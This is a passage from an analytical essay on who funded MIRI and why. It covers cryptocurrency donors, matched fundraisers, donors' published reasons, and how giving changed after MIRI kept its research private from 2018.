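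A simpler explanation is that these donors already read the same writers, and cryptocurrency gave them the money to donate. Buterin was recommending LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had published much of his work, three years before his first known gift to MIRI. McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research before Muehlhauser asked him about XRP. This explanation would also account for their choice of MIRI, whereas a general taste for risk could have led them to many other long-shot bets. Thousands of people without cryptocurrency fortunes also gave to MIRI, mostly in much smaller amounts.

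The two explanations could both be partly true, since reading might determine where donors give and a rising token price might determine how much they can give. To separate them, one would need to know how many people got rich from cryptocurrency, read LessWrong and gave MIRI nothing, and how many gave without having read LessWrong. Nobody has collected that information. No public remark shows what the anonymous investors, who gave about $17.6 million of the $24 million, had read.

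## How much did the matched fundraisers raise, and from whom?

MIRI publicly appealed to its supporters for money once or twice a year, often with a large donor promising to match what others gave. Eleven appeals between December 2012 and December 2019 raised about $7.2 million, including the matchers' money. That was a little under a third of all the gifts and grants MIRI received in those years. The December 2017 appeal alone raised more than a third of the $7.2 million, and most of its donors supplied very little of the total.

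### When does a match add money?

Usually, a large donor promised to match other people's gifts dollar for dollar, up to a cap. MIRI told supporters that this was a chance to "double your impact". Whether their impact doubled depends on what the large donor would otherwise have done with the money.

MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) offered up to $200,000 in matching funds from Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Richard Schwall. If the three would have given MIRI the full $200,000 anyway, a supporter's matched gift of $1,000 raised its income by $1,000, not $2,000. Matching donors probably would have given anyway in most cases. MIRI explained in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not it raised matching funds, and it dropped the match for that summer's fundraiser. Soares (2015), by then the executive director, wrote that the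 people who would normally put up matching money were donating directly instead.

On Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charitable appeals, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million in 2018 to match gifts to many charities, first come, first served. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), the pool ran out in the sixteenth second, by which time 11 MIRI donors had made 20 donations worth $40,072. If they had missed the match, the $40,072 of matching money would have gone to other charities. These donors therefore doubled what MIRI received from them, but they didn't increase the total Facebook and PayPal gave away. The match was worth pursuing only if they thought MIRI a better cause than those other charities.

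Peter Thiel's offer in MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014) is harder to classify. He pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 only if other donors matched it. They did, so it is unknown whether he would have withheld the $100,000 otherwise.

From the $115,000 challenge described in MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) to Thiel's in 2014, every matched appeal in the table below reached its cap. If an appeal is going to reach its cap anyway, one more gift fills the cap sooner but brings in no more of the matcher's money. The supporter with $1,000 in 2014 may therefore have added just $1,000, even if the matchers were serious about their condition.

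A single gift is most likely to matter when a fundraiser is about to fall short. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reports that the institute announced on Facebook, a few hours before the deadline, that it still needed $555. Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later. If nobody else would have given it, and the matchers would have withheld the last $555, his gift brought MIRI another $555 in matching funds.

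A match can also help by persuading people to give more than they had planned. The best evidence comes from the winter of 2013, when Thiel offered three dollars for every dollar from "new large donors", meaning people who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave at least that much. MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) reports that ten such donors gave, an unusually high number, and that the fundraiser finished three weeks early. Some of them might have given $5,000 a year or two later anyway, but the offer at least gave them a reason to give sooner.

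### Results of the appeals

The totals below include matching money. For most matched appeals up to 2014, the target is the amount other donors had to give, but for winter 2013 it is the cap on Thiel's contribution.

| Appeal | Target | Total | Donors | Matchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2010–11 | $125,000 | Up to $250,000 | – | Tallinn, Evans |
| Winter 2012 | $115,000 | $230,000 | – | – |
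| Summer 2013 | $200,000 | $400,000 | Dozens | Tallinn, Schwall, Loren Merritt, Alexei Andreev |
| Winter 2013 | $250,000 | $333,000–400,000 (estimate) | – | Thiel |
| Summer 2014 | $200,000 | Over $400,000 | 116 | Tallinn, Evans, Schwall |
| Winter 2014 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 83 | Thiel |
| Summer 2015 | Five, from $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 | None |
| Winter 2015 | – | About $330,000 (estimate) | – | – |
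| Autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $589,248 | 251 | Employers |
| December 2017 | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 | Three poker players, employers |
| November–December 2018 | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 | Poker players, Facebook and PayPal, WeTrust, employers |
| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | At least 259 | Facebook, employers |

The table probably omits some appeals from 2011 and 2012, since MIRI typically ran two a year.

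Both estimates are calculated from other figures. If Thiel had matched every gift in winter 2013 at three to one, his $250,000 would have matched $83,000 from other donors, for a total of $333,000. If each of the ten new large donors had given only $5,000, he would have matched their $50,000 with $150,000 and had $100,000 left to match other gifts dollar for dollar, for a total of $400,000. MIRI later reported that its two fundraisers in 2015 raised $960,000. Subtracting the summer total leaves about $330,000 for the winter.

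The totals also include some money that had not yet arrived. In the 2014 appeals, for example, six months of a supporter's pledged monthly gifts could be counted at once.

The summer 2015 appeal, which had no match, is a partial test of whether MIRI needed one. It raised over 50% more than the previous summer's matched appeal, from more than twice as many donors. But it also followed a very good half-year for the field, in which Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research, so the lack of a match may not explain the increase. The appeal was also unusually clear about what donations would fund. Soares said that with $500,000, a target the appeal passed, MIRI could expand to ten core researchers over the year and perhaps hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science.

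MIRI came to depend much less on its fundraisers over the decade. They brought in nearly half of its fundraising income in the year to February 2014 and 60% of its revenue in 2015, but the annual fundraiser brought in only 17% of gifts and grants in 2018 and 13% in 2019. The share fell mainly because grants and large gifts at other times had grown so much.

The appeals also date some of Thiel's gifts that other records leave undated. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists $250,000 from him in the year to February 2014, and he pledged another $250,000 in two parts the following winter. About $500,000 of his money therefore arrived after MIRI had turned to mathematics, whereas steady gifts of $250,000 a year from 2008 would have nearly run out by then. That $500,000 was only about 2% of the gifts and grants MIRI received from 2013 to 2019. His last known pledge came just before 2015, and he remembered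 that by 2015 he found the group gloomy and hostile to technology, so he may have stopped giving at about the time his opinion changed.

### Who put up the matching money?

Apart from Thiel, the early matchers were mostly people who already donated to MIRI regularly. Evans, the MIRI board member, matched gifts in winter 2010–11 and again in summer 2014. MIRI (2013) named Tallinn, Schwall, Andreev and Merritt as matchers for summer 2013. Merritt has given more over the years than Evans or Schwall.

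Schwall helped fund two matches and also tried to get his own donations matched by others. MIRI thanked him in both 2018 and 2019 as one of the donors who got up early for Facebook's matching offer. Facebook's limit in 2018 was $2,500 per donation and $20,000 per donor. Schwall has given MIRI more than half a million dollars in total.

The poker players left more of the choice to other donors. In 2017 Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, with support from Raising for Effective Giving, offered to match gifts to MIRI and nine other organisations. MIRI's donors reached its $300,000 matching cap within two weeks. The matchers had to think each of the ten charities respectable, but they didn't have to decide which was best, because the donors who sent in receipts determined how much each one got.

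The next year's challenge started with $940,000 for eight charities working on near-term causes such as malaria and animal welfare. With support from another player, Aaron Merchak, it offered $200,000 for MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving. Tom Crowley later won a large DraftKings contest and added half of his winnings. When the pool ran out a day early, Martin Crowley matched the last day's gifts himself. The challenge matched $229,000 in gifts to MIRI, about 8% of a total of more than $2.7 million. Like Vitalik Buterin, the players as a group put most of their money into causes where donors can measure results more easily.

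Employers who matched donations did even less to evaluate the research. Many companies match their employees' gifts to registered charities, and these programmes added over $62,000 during the 2018 fundraiser. The companies probably would not have given this money to MIRI if their employees hadn't donated first.

WeTrust, a platform for donating ether, tried a more unusual matching scheme in November 2018. It used a model by Glen Weyl, Zoë Hitzig and Buterin in which a charity's match depends on how many donors it has as well as how much it raises. In the model's pure form, a charity receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. A single $100 gift therefore gets no match, while four $25 gifts become $400, because each has a square root of 5 and the square of 20 is 400. WeTrust had a fixed amount of matching money, so it couldn't pay out whatever the formula produced, and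 some of MIRI's supporters tried hard to work out which version of the formula it was using.

MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, against 22 for the next charity, and took over 91% of the matching pool. It received only about $31,000 in ether from the whole campaign, but having more donors directly increased that amount.

Matching money made up about 37% of the 2018 appeal. Most of it came from sources that might well have given it to other charities or kept it. That makes the 2018 matches more valuable to MIRI than those of 2013 and 2014, when its own large donors would probably have given anyway.

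### Who gave in December 2017?

MIRI's 2017 fundraiser was its most successful, and about two-thirds of the money was cryptocurrency. MIRI published an unusually detailed breakdown of the donations. The shares and the last row in the table below are calculated by subtraction and division.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | 30.5% |
| 42 donors who gave $5,000–50,000 | $631,595 | 25.2% |
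| Christian Calderon | $367,575 | 14.7% |
| The poker players' match | $300,000 | 12.0% |
| 75 donors who gave $500–5,000 | $113,556 | 4.5% |
| BERI | $100,000 | 4.0% |
| Marius van Voorden | $59,251 | 2.4% |
| Not in any published category | $168,678 | 6.7% |

The last row presumably includes everyone who gave less than $500. Of the 358 donors, 237 remain after subtracting the four large donors and the 117 people in the two bands. If each of them gave less than $500, together they gave less than $118,500, so at least $50,000 of the unassigned money must have come from somewhere else. Employers are the most likely source, because MIRI reported that over $100,000 was associated with employer matching that month but didn't say where it falls in the breakdown.

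About 312 of the 358 donors (87%) gave less than $5,000 each, and together they supplied between 4.5% and 9.3% of the money. The average donor gave more than $6,000, excluding the poker players' match, but the typical donor gave less than $500.

The 42 donors in the middle were much more important. Without the match and the four gifts over $50,000, the appeal would still have raised about $914,000, 69% of it from these donors. That would have passed the second target of $850,000, which MIRI said would put it on track to fund its planned expansion for the next few years. It planned to hire around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. MIRI (2017) had left large surprise gifts out of its targets because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". The middle donors gave nearly enough to pay for the expansion MIRI had planned, and Buterin and Calderon paid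 for much of what went beyond it.

### Did small donors sustain MIRI?

Donors who gave under $5,000 clearly did not supply most of the money in 2017. MIRI hasn't published a similar breakdown by gift size for its other appeals, but its comments on them suggest the same pattern. In 2019 it received no gift over $100,000 and only two over $50,000, yet those two made up at least 16% of the total. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* says MIRI's results tend to depend heavily on one to four large donors each year, many of whom give once or sporadically.

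The claim is more accurate for the first years of the mathematical programme. In the year to February 2014, MIRI's only grant was free advertising from Google. Its fundraising income of about $1.66 million included $525,000 from Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Thiel and $100,000 from Tallinn. Other individuals and their employers gave $690,000, or 42% of the total.

But those other individuals included the rest of the summer 2013 matchers. Tallinn gave $100,000 in the whole year, so Merritt, Schwall and Andreev must have put up at least half of the $200,000 match. Everyone else therefore gave at most $590,000, or 36%, and some of those people gave large amounts too. Small donors certainly helped MIRI hire its first full-time researchers, but MIRI also relied on large donors.

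Donor counts can also be misleading. McCaleb launched Stellar's currency in the summer of 2014, and MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reports that over 3,000 accounts gave the organization more than 850,000 of the new coins, or about 280 each. MIRI didn't count these gifts toward the appeal. If MIRI's lifetime figure of 4,872 contributors includes those accounts, they could make up more than half of it.

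Appeals with many donors provided steadier income than the large gifts. Without the matching money of 2018 and the Facebook match of 2019, MIRI's main appeals of 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2019 each raised between about $550,000 and $630,000. The totals in the table vary more because they include that money. The amount raised in the 2016 appeal was a third of MIRI's budget. It's easier to offer a researcher a job when several hundred people will probably give again next year than when one person might send ether. Supporters could also respond when MIRI was short of money, as they did when the 2016 appeal ended $160,000 below its target and donors made up the difference by 22 December.

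Small donors also secured money from Facebook, WeTrust and the poker players that MIRI could not have claimed by itself. In 2014 they won MIRI more than $60,000 in matching funds and prizes through Silicon Valley Gives, another giving event, from sources that MIRI said would not otherwise have supported it. Some small donors later became large donors, which Thiel's three-to-one offer encouraged.

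They may also have reassured larger givers. A wealthy donor who can't judge a proof can still see that 263 people were willing to pay for more of them, and Thiel's condition makes most sense if he cared about that. But the number of donors is weak evidence about the quality of the research. MIRI wrote in its review of 2013 that it was still very hard to find new donors among people without long exposure to effective altruism, rationality or the risks of AI. Most of the 263 had therefore probably heard much the same arguments from much the same writers, so a large donor would have been wrong to treat their gifts as 263 independent judgements of the mathematics.

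## What reasons did community donors give?

The community donors who publicly explained their donations mostly said that MIRI was doing work nobody else would do, and that its researchers might understand something outsiders had missed. Few claimed to have followed all the mathematics. These donors were a small and unusually analytical group, and several knew MIRI's staff, so their reasons may not be typical of MIRI's 4,872 contributors.

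Donors' fullest explanations date from late 2016, after MIRI's autumn appeal ended $160,000 short of its target. MIRI (2016) pointed potential donors to four recent evaluations, which it called "external endorsements". Only two of the four writers said they were giving to MIRI themselves.

| Writer | Who he was | Did he give to MIRI? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Hoskin | Investment analyst, once a summer fellow at the Singularity Institute | Yes, $94,369 over the years |
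| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Yes, for the first time; amount unknown |
| Nick Beckstead | Open Philanthropy staff member, formerly at FHI | Put his own money into a fund he helped to run |
| Daniel Dewey | Open Philanthropy staff member | Unknown |

Some of these endorsements were qualified. Beckstead and Dewey contributed to a list of suggestions for individual donors, which Open Philanthropy warned readers not to take as outright recommendations. Beckstead put MIRI first among AI charities because he saw a bigger funding gap there than at FHI. Dewey suggested MIRI but repeated his organisation's "strong reservations" about MIRI's past research.

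### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

All four writers took the danger from AI seriously, which is a reason to donate, though not necessarily to MIRI. Holden Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog in 2010 that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. In the same post, he said he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

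Some supporters argued that if the institute's goal is important enough, even a minute chance of success makes it the best charity in the world. This seemed to make the quality of the institute irrelevant. Karnofsky called the argument Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that a chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God.

Suppose a stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives, and you think there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it. A quadrillion divided by a trillion is 1,000, so on average your $5 saves 1,000 lives, which no real charity can match. If you decide that the chance is a thousand times smaller, he can promise a thousand times more lives. Anyone who decides by this arithmetic alone will give money to whoever makes the largest promise.

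In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that most of the institute's supporters he met in its early years relied mainly on this argument. The institute's staff had told him in 2011 that the institute rejected it, and the term "Pascal's mugging" had come from the institute.

He was recalling his own impression of an unknown number of people, all of whom had chosen to argue with a charity evaluator. The argument appears in none of the four evaluations from 2016. Donors may have become more careful by then, or those who publish their reasoning may always have been more careful than those who don't.

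Pascal's mugging is also easy to confuse with the ordinary fact that one gift rarely decides anything. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of MIRI's research had a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The research cost about $1.75 million in 2016, so a $1,000 gift paid for 1/1,750 of it and added, on average, a 1-in-1.75-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. The chance that one vote decides an election is also tiny, yet people have good reasons to vote. The donor is paying for a small share of a project whose chance of success is worth taking seriously. The supporters Karnofsky described couldn't use this defence, because they said the whole project's chance could be as small as you like.

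By rejecting the argument, the institute took on the job of showing that its own chance of success was reasonably large.

### Karnofsky's case against giving

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that the institute had failed to show this. He posted the critique on LessWrong, where many of the institute's donors would see it. He had first raised some of his objections in 2011, including his argument about AI that only gives advice, which he now called "tool" AI.

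He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superhuman AI and had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on. He reasoned that the argument might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a false picture of the world, and that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

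This objection is stronger against switching on such a machine than against studying the theory, since someone who expects a hurried proof to be wrong has a reason to start the work early. But it does undermine the reasoning of any donor who thought a valid proof would settle the matter.

Karnofsky also estimated a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. That left a chance of up to 10% that the idea would matter, which is not negligible. A donor could have accepted this estimate and still thought the theory a reasonable gamble if the team was good enough.

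He doubted that too, because he still saw few impressive achievements and little to support the staff's belief in their own superior rationality. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but wrote that good essays about basketball don't show that their author can play. Somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, 22% of that year's budget. Peter Thiel's support did not impress him either, because he could find no statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views.

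Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving, partly because it would push the institute to improve. He suggested that people set on reducing the risk of human extinction keep their money in a donor-advised fund until a better organisation appeared.

Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, read a draft of the post. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He put the argument about tool AI in the second group. In a comment under the post, he added that the institute was making comprehensive changes. His reply is a good answer to the complaints about management, and Karnofsky later agreed that MIRI had improved its operations, but it doesn't address whether the theory would ever be relevant.

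Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger between 2012 and 2015. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made much the same case as MIRI. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and he found the published criticisms weak. He didn't see any AI researchers using his argument about tools, and newer methods of training AI suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. Early donors can fairly claim to have recognised an important problem years before he did, though Open Philanthropy, where he was a leading decision-maker, still doubted MIRI's mathematical approach in 2016.

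### Would anyone else have done the work?

Hoskin's main reason for giving was an organisation's research output relative to its budget. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Evaluation*, Hoskin (2016) read the year's papers from each AI safety organisation and compared them with its budget, much as an analyst compares companies. He had no measure equivalent to profits or lives saved, so he judged each paper partly by whether someone unconcerned with safety would have written it anyway. He repeated the review every year until at least 2020, when he published it as *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* under his pseudonym, Larks.

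In 2016 he was more confident that FHI's work would be useful than that MIRI's would. He thought it quite likely that someone could build general AI in a way that made MIRI's plans unworkable, for instance by just adding enough layers to a neural network. He still decided to give somewhat more to MIRI than to FHI, because he believed that nobody else would do MIRI's research if it stopped, and that if MIRI was right, its work was more vital. He published this decision in a simple cipher so readers could reach their own conclusions first.

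It can make sense to fund a less promising paper if other people are less likely to write it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a paper from FHI has a 10% chance of mattering, and there is a 50% chance that someone else would have written it. Funding it then has a 5% chance of making a difference. If a paper from MIRI has a 6% chance of mattering, but there is only a 10% chance that someone else would have written it, funding it has a 5.4% chance of making a difference, so it is the better choice. But if the MIRI paper has only a 1% chance of mattering, funding it has at most a 1% chance of making a difference, even if nobody else would write it.

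In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) wrote that he had previously preferred other ways of giving because he wanted AI safety to become a normal part of AI research. By 2016 that was happening, and he thought the new work was shorter of people than of money. MIRI had candidates to hire but had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this favoured MIRI over other technical safety work by a factor of 5 to 20 for people giving money rather than labour, though he was very unsure of the number.

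He wasn't convinced that MIRI's agenda, or anyone else's, would solve the problem. He wanted the field to pursue a range of approaches, so he thought the case for funding MIRI grew stronger as others funded different work and MIRI's share of the total shrank.

This argument is sensible, but it applies to almost any unpopular approach. A portfolio needs a minimum standard for inclusion, and here the donors had to rely on their judgement of MIRI. Karnofsky had warned in 2012 that being the only group working on a cause is not a good reason to support it. He also used to treat experts' lack of interest as a sign that they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. By 2016 he thought this had been a mistake, because no existing field of experts covered the question. If he was right, donors could infer very little from the neglect of MIRI's problems about whether those problems were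 worth solving.

### Trust in the researchers

Cotton-Barratt had talked with MIRI's researchers for about three years. He followed some of their reasoning, but in other cases he couldn't see the full force of the intuitions behind their choices. He counted this against them because he thought true and natural ideas tend to be easier to explain.

He gave it less weight because of his experience with decision theory, which he had thought was pretty irrelevant to AI safety. MIRI's staff repeatedly failed to persuade him otherwise, then succeeded more than a year later. He took this as good evidence that they sometimes had correct intuitions about important matters before they could express them.

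This one success is some evidence for trusting the unexplained intuitions of MIRI's researchers, but it can't show how often they are right. To estimate that, he would have needed to count the ideas the researchers eventually dropped as well as the one that won him over. He also only came to see ways decision theory might matter, which is much less than seeing that it had made an AI safer.

Dewey thought MIRI was unusually good at concentrating on whatever it believed would be most effective, and he valued this even though he disagreed with its judgement. He also thought the field benefited from having some people who were pessimistic about standard methods. Both are reasons to want MIRI to exist even if its theorems turn out not to be useful.

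The academics who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy were less impressed. Cotton-Barratt called the resulting comparison with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought the reviewers may have focused too much on solutions, when much of MIRI's achievement was in stating the problems precisely. He also noted that they had not considered a paper he admired on the foundations of game theory. He accepted that MIRI's writing had often been unclear.

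A critic commenting on MIRI's 2016 appeal asked how well it expected to do at publishing its work and winning academics' esteem. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the organisation existed partly to do research that universities and companies had little incentive to do. MIRI was submitting *Logical Induction* to journals and planned to publish more at leading conferences, but he saw no point in recreating the academic pressure to publish. The critic replied that if MIRI was doing good research, he expected to see more signs of it, such as publications, academic endorsements or collaborations. He found it hard to believe that even experts needed long discussions with MIRI to appreciate its work.

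The critic had also bet $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. Carl Shulman, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, took the other side and won. It was a rare case of someone losing money on a testable prediction about MIRI's research, but the bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, which had changed largely because of one very positive review of logical induction.

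### Donors who could read the mathematics

Hoskin wrote that he "didn't really follow the maths" of one attempt at logical uncertainty, and a year later he found another paper on the subject impressive without really understanding it. He did understand the main idea of *Logical Induction*, which he called a very impressive paper. As an investment analyst, he was well placed to appreciate its central device, a market that no trader can exploit. That background doesn't help in judging whether AI designers will ever need such a device.

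Hoskin (2017), in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, complained that MIRI had put much of its best work on an online forum without writing it up as papers, so outsiders could hardly evaluate it. He saw no new paper as important as *Logical Induction*, and called MIRI "a long-shot bet" on its own view of the situation. He still planned a significant donation, because he thought MIRI was basically irreplaceable. He made the same decision as before despite being less able to judge the mathematics, which suggests that the mathematics was not his main reason for donating.

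Some donors could read the proofs easily. MIRI's list of contributors includes at least seven people who have worked as AI safety researchers.

| Donor | Lifetime total | Research background |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | $117,199 | Former MIRI researcher |
| Buck Shlegeris | $72,684 | Former MIRI researcher, later head of Redwood Research |
| Mihály Bárász | $51,623 | Joined MIRI's research staff in 2016 |
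| Nate Soares | $33,230 | MIRI researcher, later its executive director |
| Sam Eisenstat | $12,356 | Former MIRI researcher |
| Ryan Carey | $10,172 | Assistant research fellow at MIRI in 2016 |
| Richard Ngo | $10,055 | Researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI |

Their gifts total about $307,000, less than 2% of what named people on the list have given. Six of the seven worked at MIRI, and the list doesn't show whether they gave before, during or after their time there. A researcher who gives back part of a salary is probably sincere about the work, but has also built a career on it.

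The researchers who gave usually had some connection to MIRI beyond understanding its proofs, and donors without such a connection generally relied on someone else's understanding. The ability to follow the proofs doesn't seem to have motivated people to give. Open Philanthropy's reviewers could follow them and mostly found them unimpressive.

### Loyalty and friendship

A less flattering explanation is that people gave because their friends worked at MIRI. In 2011, Singularity Institute staff told Karnofsky that the fellows programme for live-in visitors had "almost paid for itself" in donations. If that was right, visitors who lived alongside the staff gave a lot, which lends this explanation some support.

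But a visitor to the programme would also have heard the institute's arguments every day, and people already convinced by them were more likely to apply. Because friendship and belief occurred together, the donations can't show which one mattered.

Hoskin had been one of those summer fellows and disclosed that he had friends at MIRI and several other organisations. He criticised Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI because some of its analysts had housemates or partners connected to the people they were assessing. A reader who commented on Hoskin's 2017 review said he had given to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group, the year before, but was now giving to MIRI because of his positive experience of working there. That experience may have taught the reader how good MIRI's research was, made him fond of the place, or both.

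Several kinds of evidence could separate loyalty from belief. One could look for people who knew the staff well and didn't give, people who gave without knowing anyone, and donors who treated organisations without friends in them just as generously. A few cases exist:

- Cotton-Barratt knew several of MIRI's staff and talked with its researchers for years before he gave anything. His opinion of its approach had barely changed by 2016, but other funding had.
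- Hoskin gave significantly to GCRI in 2017, although it was the only group among those he listed where he had no friends. He told readers who worried about bias to put more weight on it.
- Beckstead ranked MIRI above FHI, where he used to work.
- A former MIRI executive then at Open Philanthropy, evidently Muehlhauser, also gave in 2016. He commented that his reasons and reservations were strikingly similar to Cotton-Barratt's, although they had come to the question from different backgrounds.

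The first three cases are evidence against simple loyalty as a motive. Muehlhauser's is ambiguous because, as a former executive, he has obvious ties to the organisation whatever reasons he gives. All four men were also writing for readers who admire impartial reasoning, so few people in their position would say they gave to please their friends.

Loyalty could also influence donors indirectly. A donor may know nobody at MIRI but spend years among people who respect it, and come to find its arguments more convincing than a stranger would. Cotton-Barratt's trust in intuitions he couldn't follow depended on long conversations that most donors never had. Such trust can be reasonable, since we often learn who is reliable by knowing them, but the resulting belief rests partly on friendship.

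Surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers can help show who gives, but they can't represent all of MIRI's donors, because people choose whether to answer and the most committed members are probably the most likely to. To test the loyalty explanation, researchers would have to ask donors whom they knew at MIRI when they first gave, and also survey people who had read the same essays but given nothing.

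## Did donors leave when the research went private, stalled and was dropped?

Some donors held back as MIRI's research changed, but most of the fall in the money raised by its appeals had other causes. MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private, admitted in December 2020 that its newest line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. Each change gave donors who were paying for mathematics a reason to stop. However, MIRI received what were then its two largest gifts from individuals after it admitted failure, and at least 155 earlier supporters gave again in 2025, when the money was mostly for policy and publicity.

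### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Alongside its agent foundations research, MIRI had been writing software since 2017 to test ideas for a new kind of AI that its makers could understand from the start. In November 2018, Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would now keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

One reason for keeping the research private was that an insight into making AI safe might also help someone make AI more powerful, and Soares thought it very hard to tell beforehand which insights would. He compared interval arithmetic, which tracks the errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, with probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats by itself but was central to how people came to build programs that can. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding some ideas before they had fully formed them, and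 they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. Soares also thought that writing for outsiders took time and that they would get little from half-finished ideas.

He expected the policy to make fundraising harder, because donors would see less of the work, and expected MIRI to bear the full cost. He thought MIRI could afford it because money was less scarce than before. Much of that money came from the cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 and 2018, which made it easier for MIRI to show later donors less of its work.

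Outsiders had never been able to tell whether the research made AI safer. They had been able to check the proofs, but once the research went private, they often couldn't. Soares said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, about when an agent can trust its successor, and promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". Donors had been funding work on this problem for years, but for the time being they had to take his word for the solution. More than a year later, one supporter was still hoping MIRI would write it up.

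### What happened to the winter appeals

MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) told supporters about the policy and opened the annual appeal. That appeal raised 62% less than the 2017 one, and the 2019 appeal raised 37% less than the 2018 one. Lower cryptocurrency donations and matching funds accounted for most of each fall.

| Appeal | Total | Cryptocurrency | Outside matching | Everything else | Donors |
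|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,505,000 | $1,653,000 | Counted as cryptocurrency | $852,000 | 358 |
| 2018 | $952,000 | $57,000 | $290,000 | $605,000 | 348 |
| 2019 | $601,000 | Not published | $46,000 | $555,000, including any cryptocurrency | At least 259 |

"Outside matching" here means money from the poker players, Facebook and PayPal, and WeTrust. Employer matching is under "everything else". The cryptocurrency figures and the 2018 matching figure are approximate because they come from percentages MIRI published.

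From 2017 to 2018, cryptocurrency gifts fell by more than the total did. "Everything else" also fell, by about $250,000, though the 2017 figure included $100,000 from the grantmaker BERI. Donors had five weeks to react to the policy, so it may have caused some of this drop. But a new American tax law made deductions for gifts less useful to many people starting in 2018, so they may have given early, in December 2017. MIRI had also been telling supporters who asked that it preferred to get their money sooner.

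From 2018 to 2019 the total fell by $351,000, and the loss of outside matching accounts for about 70% of that. Other money, including cryptocurrency, fell by roughly $106,000, or 16%. MIRI listed eight possible causes for the poor result in 2019 and didn't claim to know which mattered most. Besides matching, they were:

- **Cryptocurrency prices.** Some donors told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price for ether. But cryptocurrency holders had given only about $57,000 in the 2018 appeal, so they could explain about half of the $106,000 at most.
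- **Tax.** The new law was already in force during the 2018 appeal. It could explain a further fall only if donors had begun to change the timing of their gifts, for example by giving two years' worth at once.
- **Chance.** The result usually depends on a few large donors, and one more in 2019 could have closed the gap.
- **Growth.** MIRI's budget had grown a great deal, so some people may have thought that it had less use for another gift.
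- **Earlier giving.** Some supporters may have already given in 2017 or 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019.
- **Changes of career.** Some people had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate, and then left to work on the problems directly.
- **Secrecy.** Several donors told MIRI's fundraiser that they disagreed with the policy, or that they no longer had enough information to compare MIRI with other charities.

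The timing fits secrecy fairly well, since the research had been private for a year by December 2019. But secrecy can explain only part of the $106,000, because the other explanations account for some of it too. It therefore probably cost the 2019 appeal less than a sixth of its ordinary income, unless something else was pushing gifts up. MIRI had also missed its target in 2016, before it had any such policy, and had raised almost the same amount as in 2019. In its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), MIRI guessed that donors were waiting until the end of the year to decide.

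Large grants complicate the comparison further. Open Philanthropy raised its support from $1.4 million in 2018 to $2.31 million in 2019, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site whose figures need some caution. Secrecy didn't drive away all professional grantmakers, but a funder that large could ask to see private work, unlike someone giving $200. Small donors who saw the larger grant might reasonably have concluded that MIRI needed their money less.

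If those figures are right, MIRI's income from everyone else fell from about $4.1 million to $2.2 million. But $1.5 million of the 2018 income came from an Ethereum investor and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose gifts MIRI had announced months before the new policy. Without those gifts, the fall was about 14%, close to the 16% fall in the appeals.

### Donors who objected

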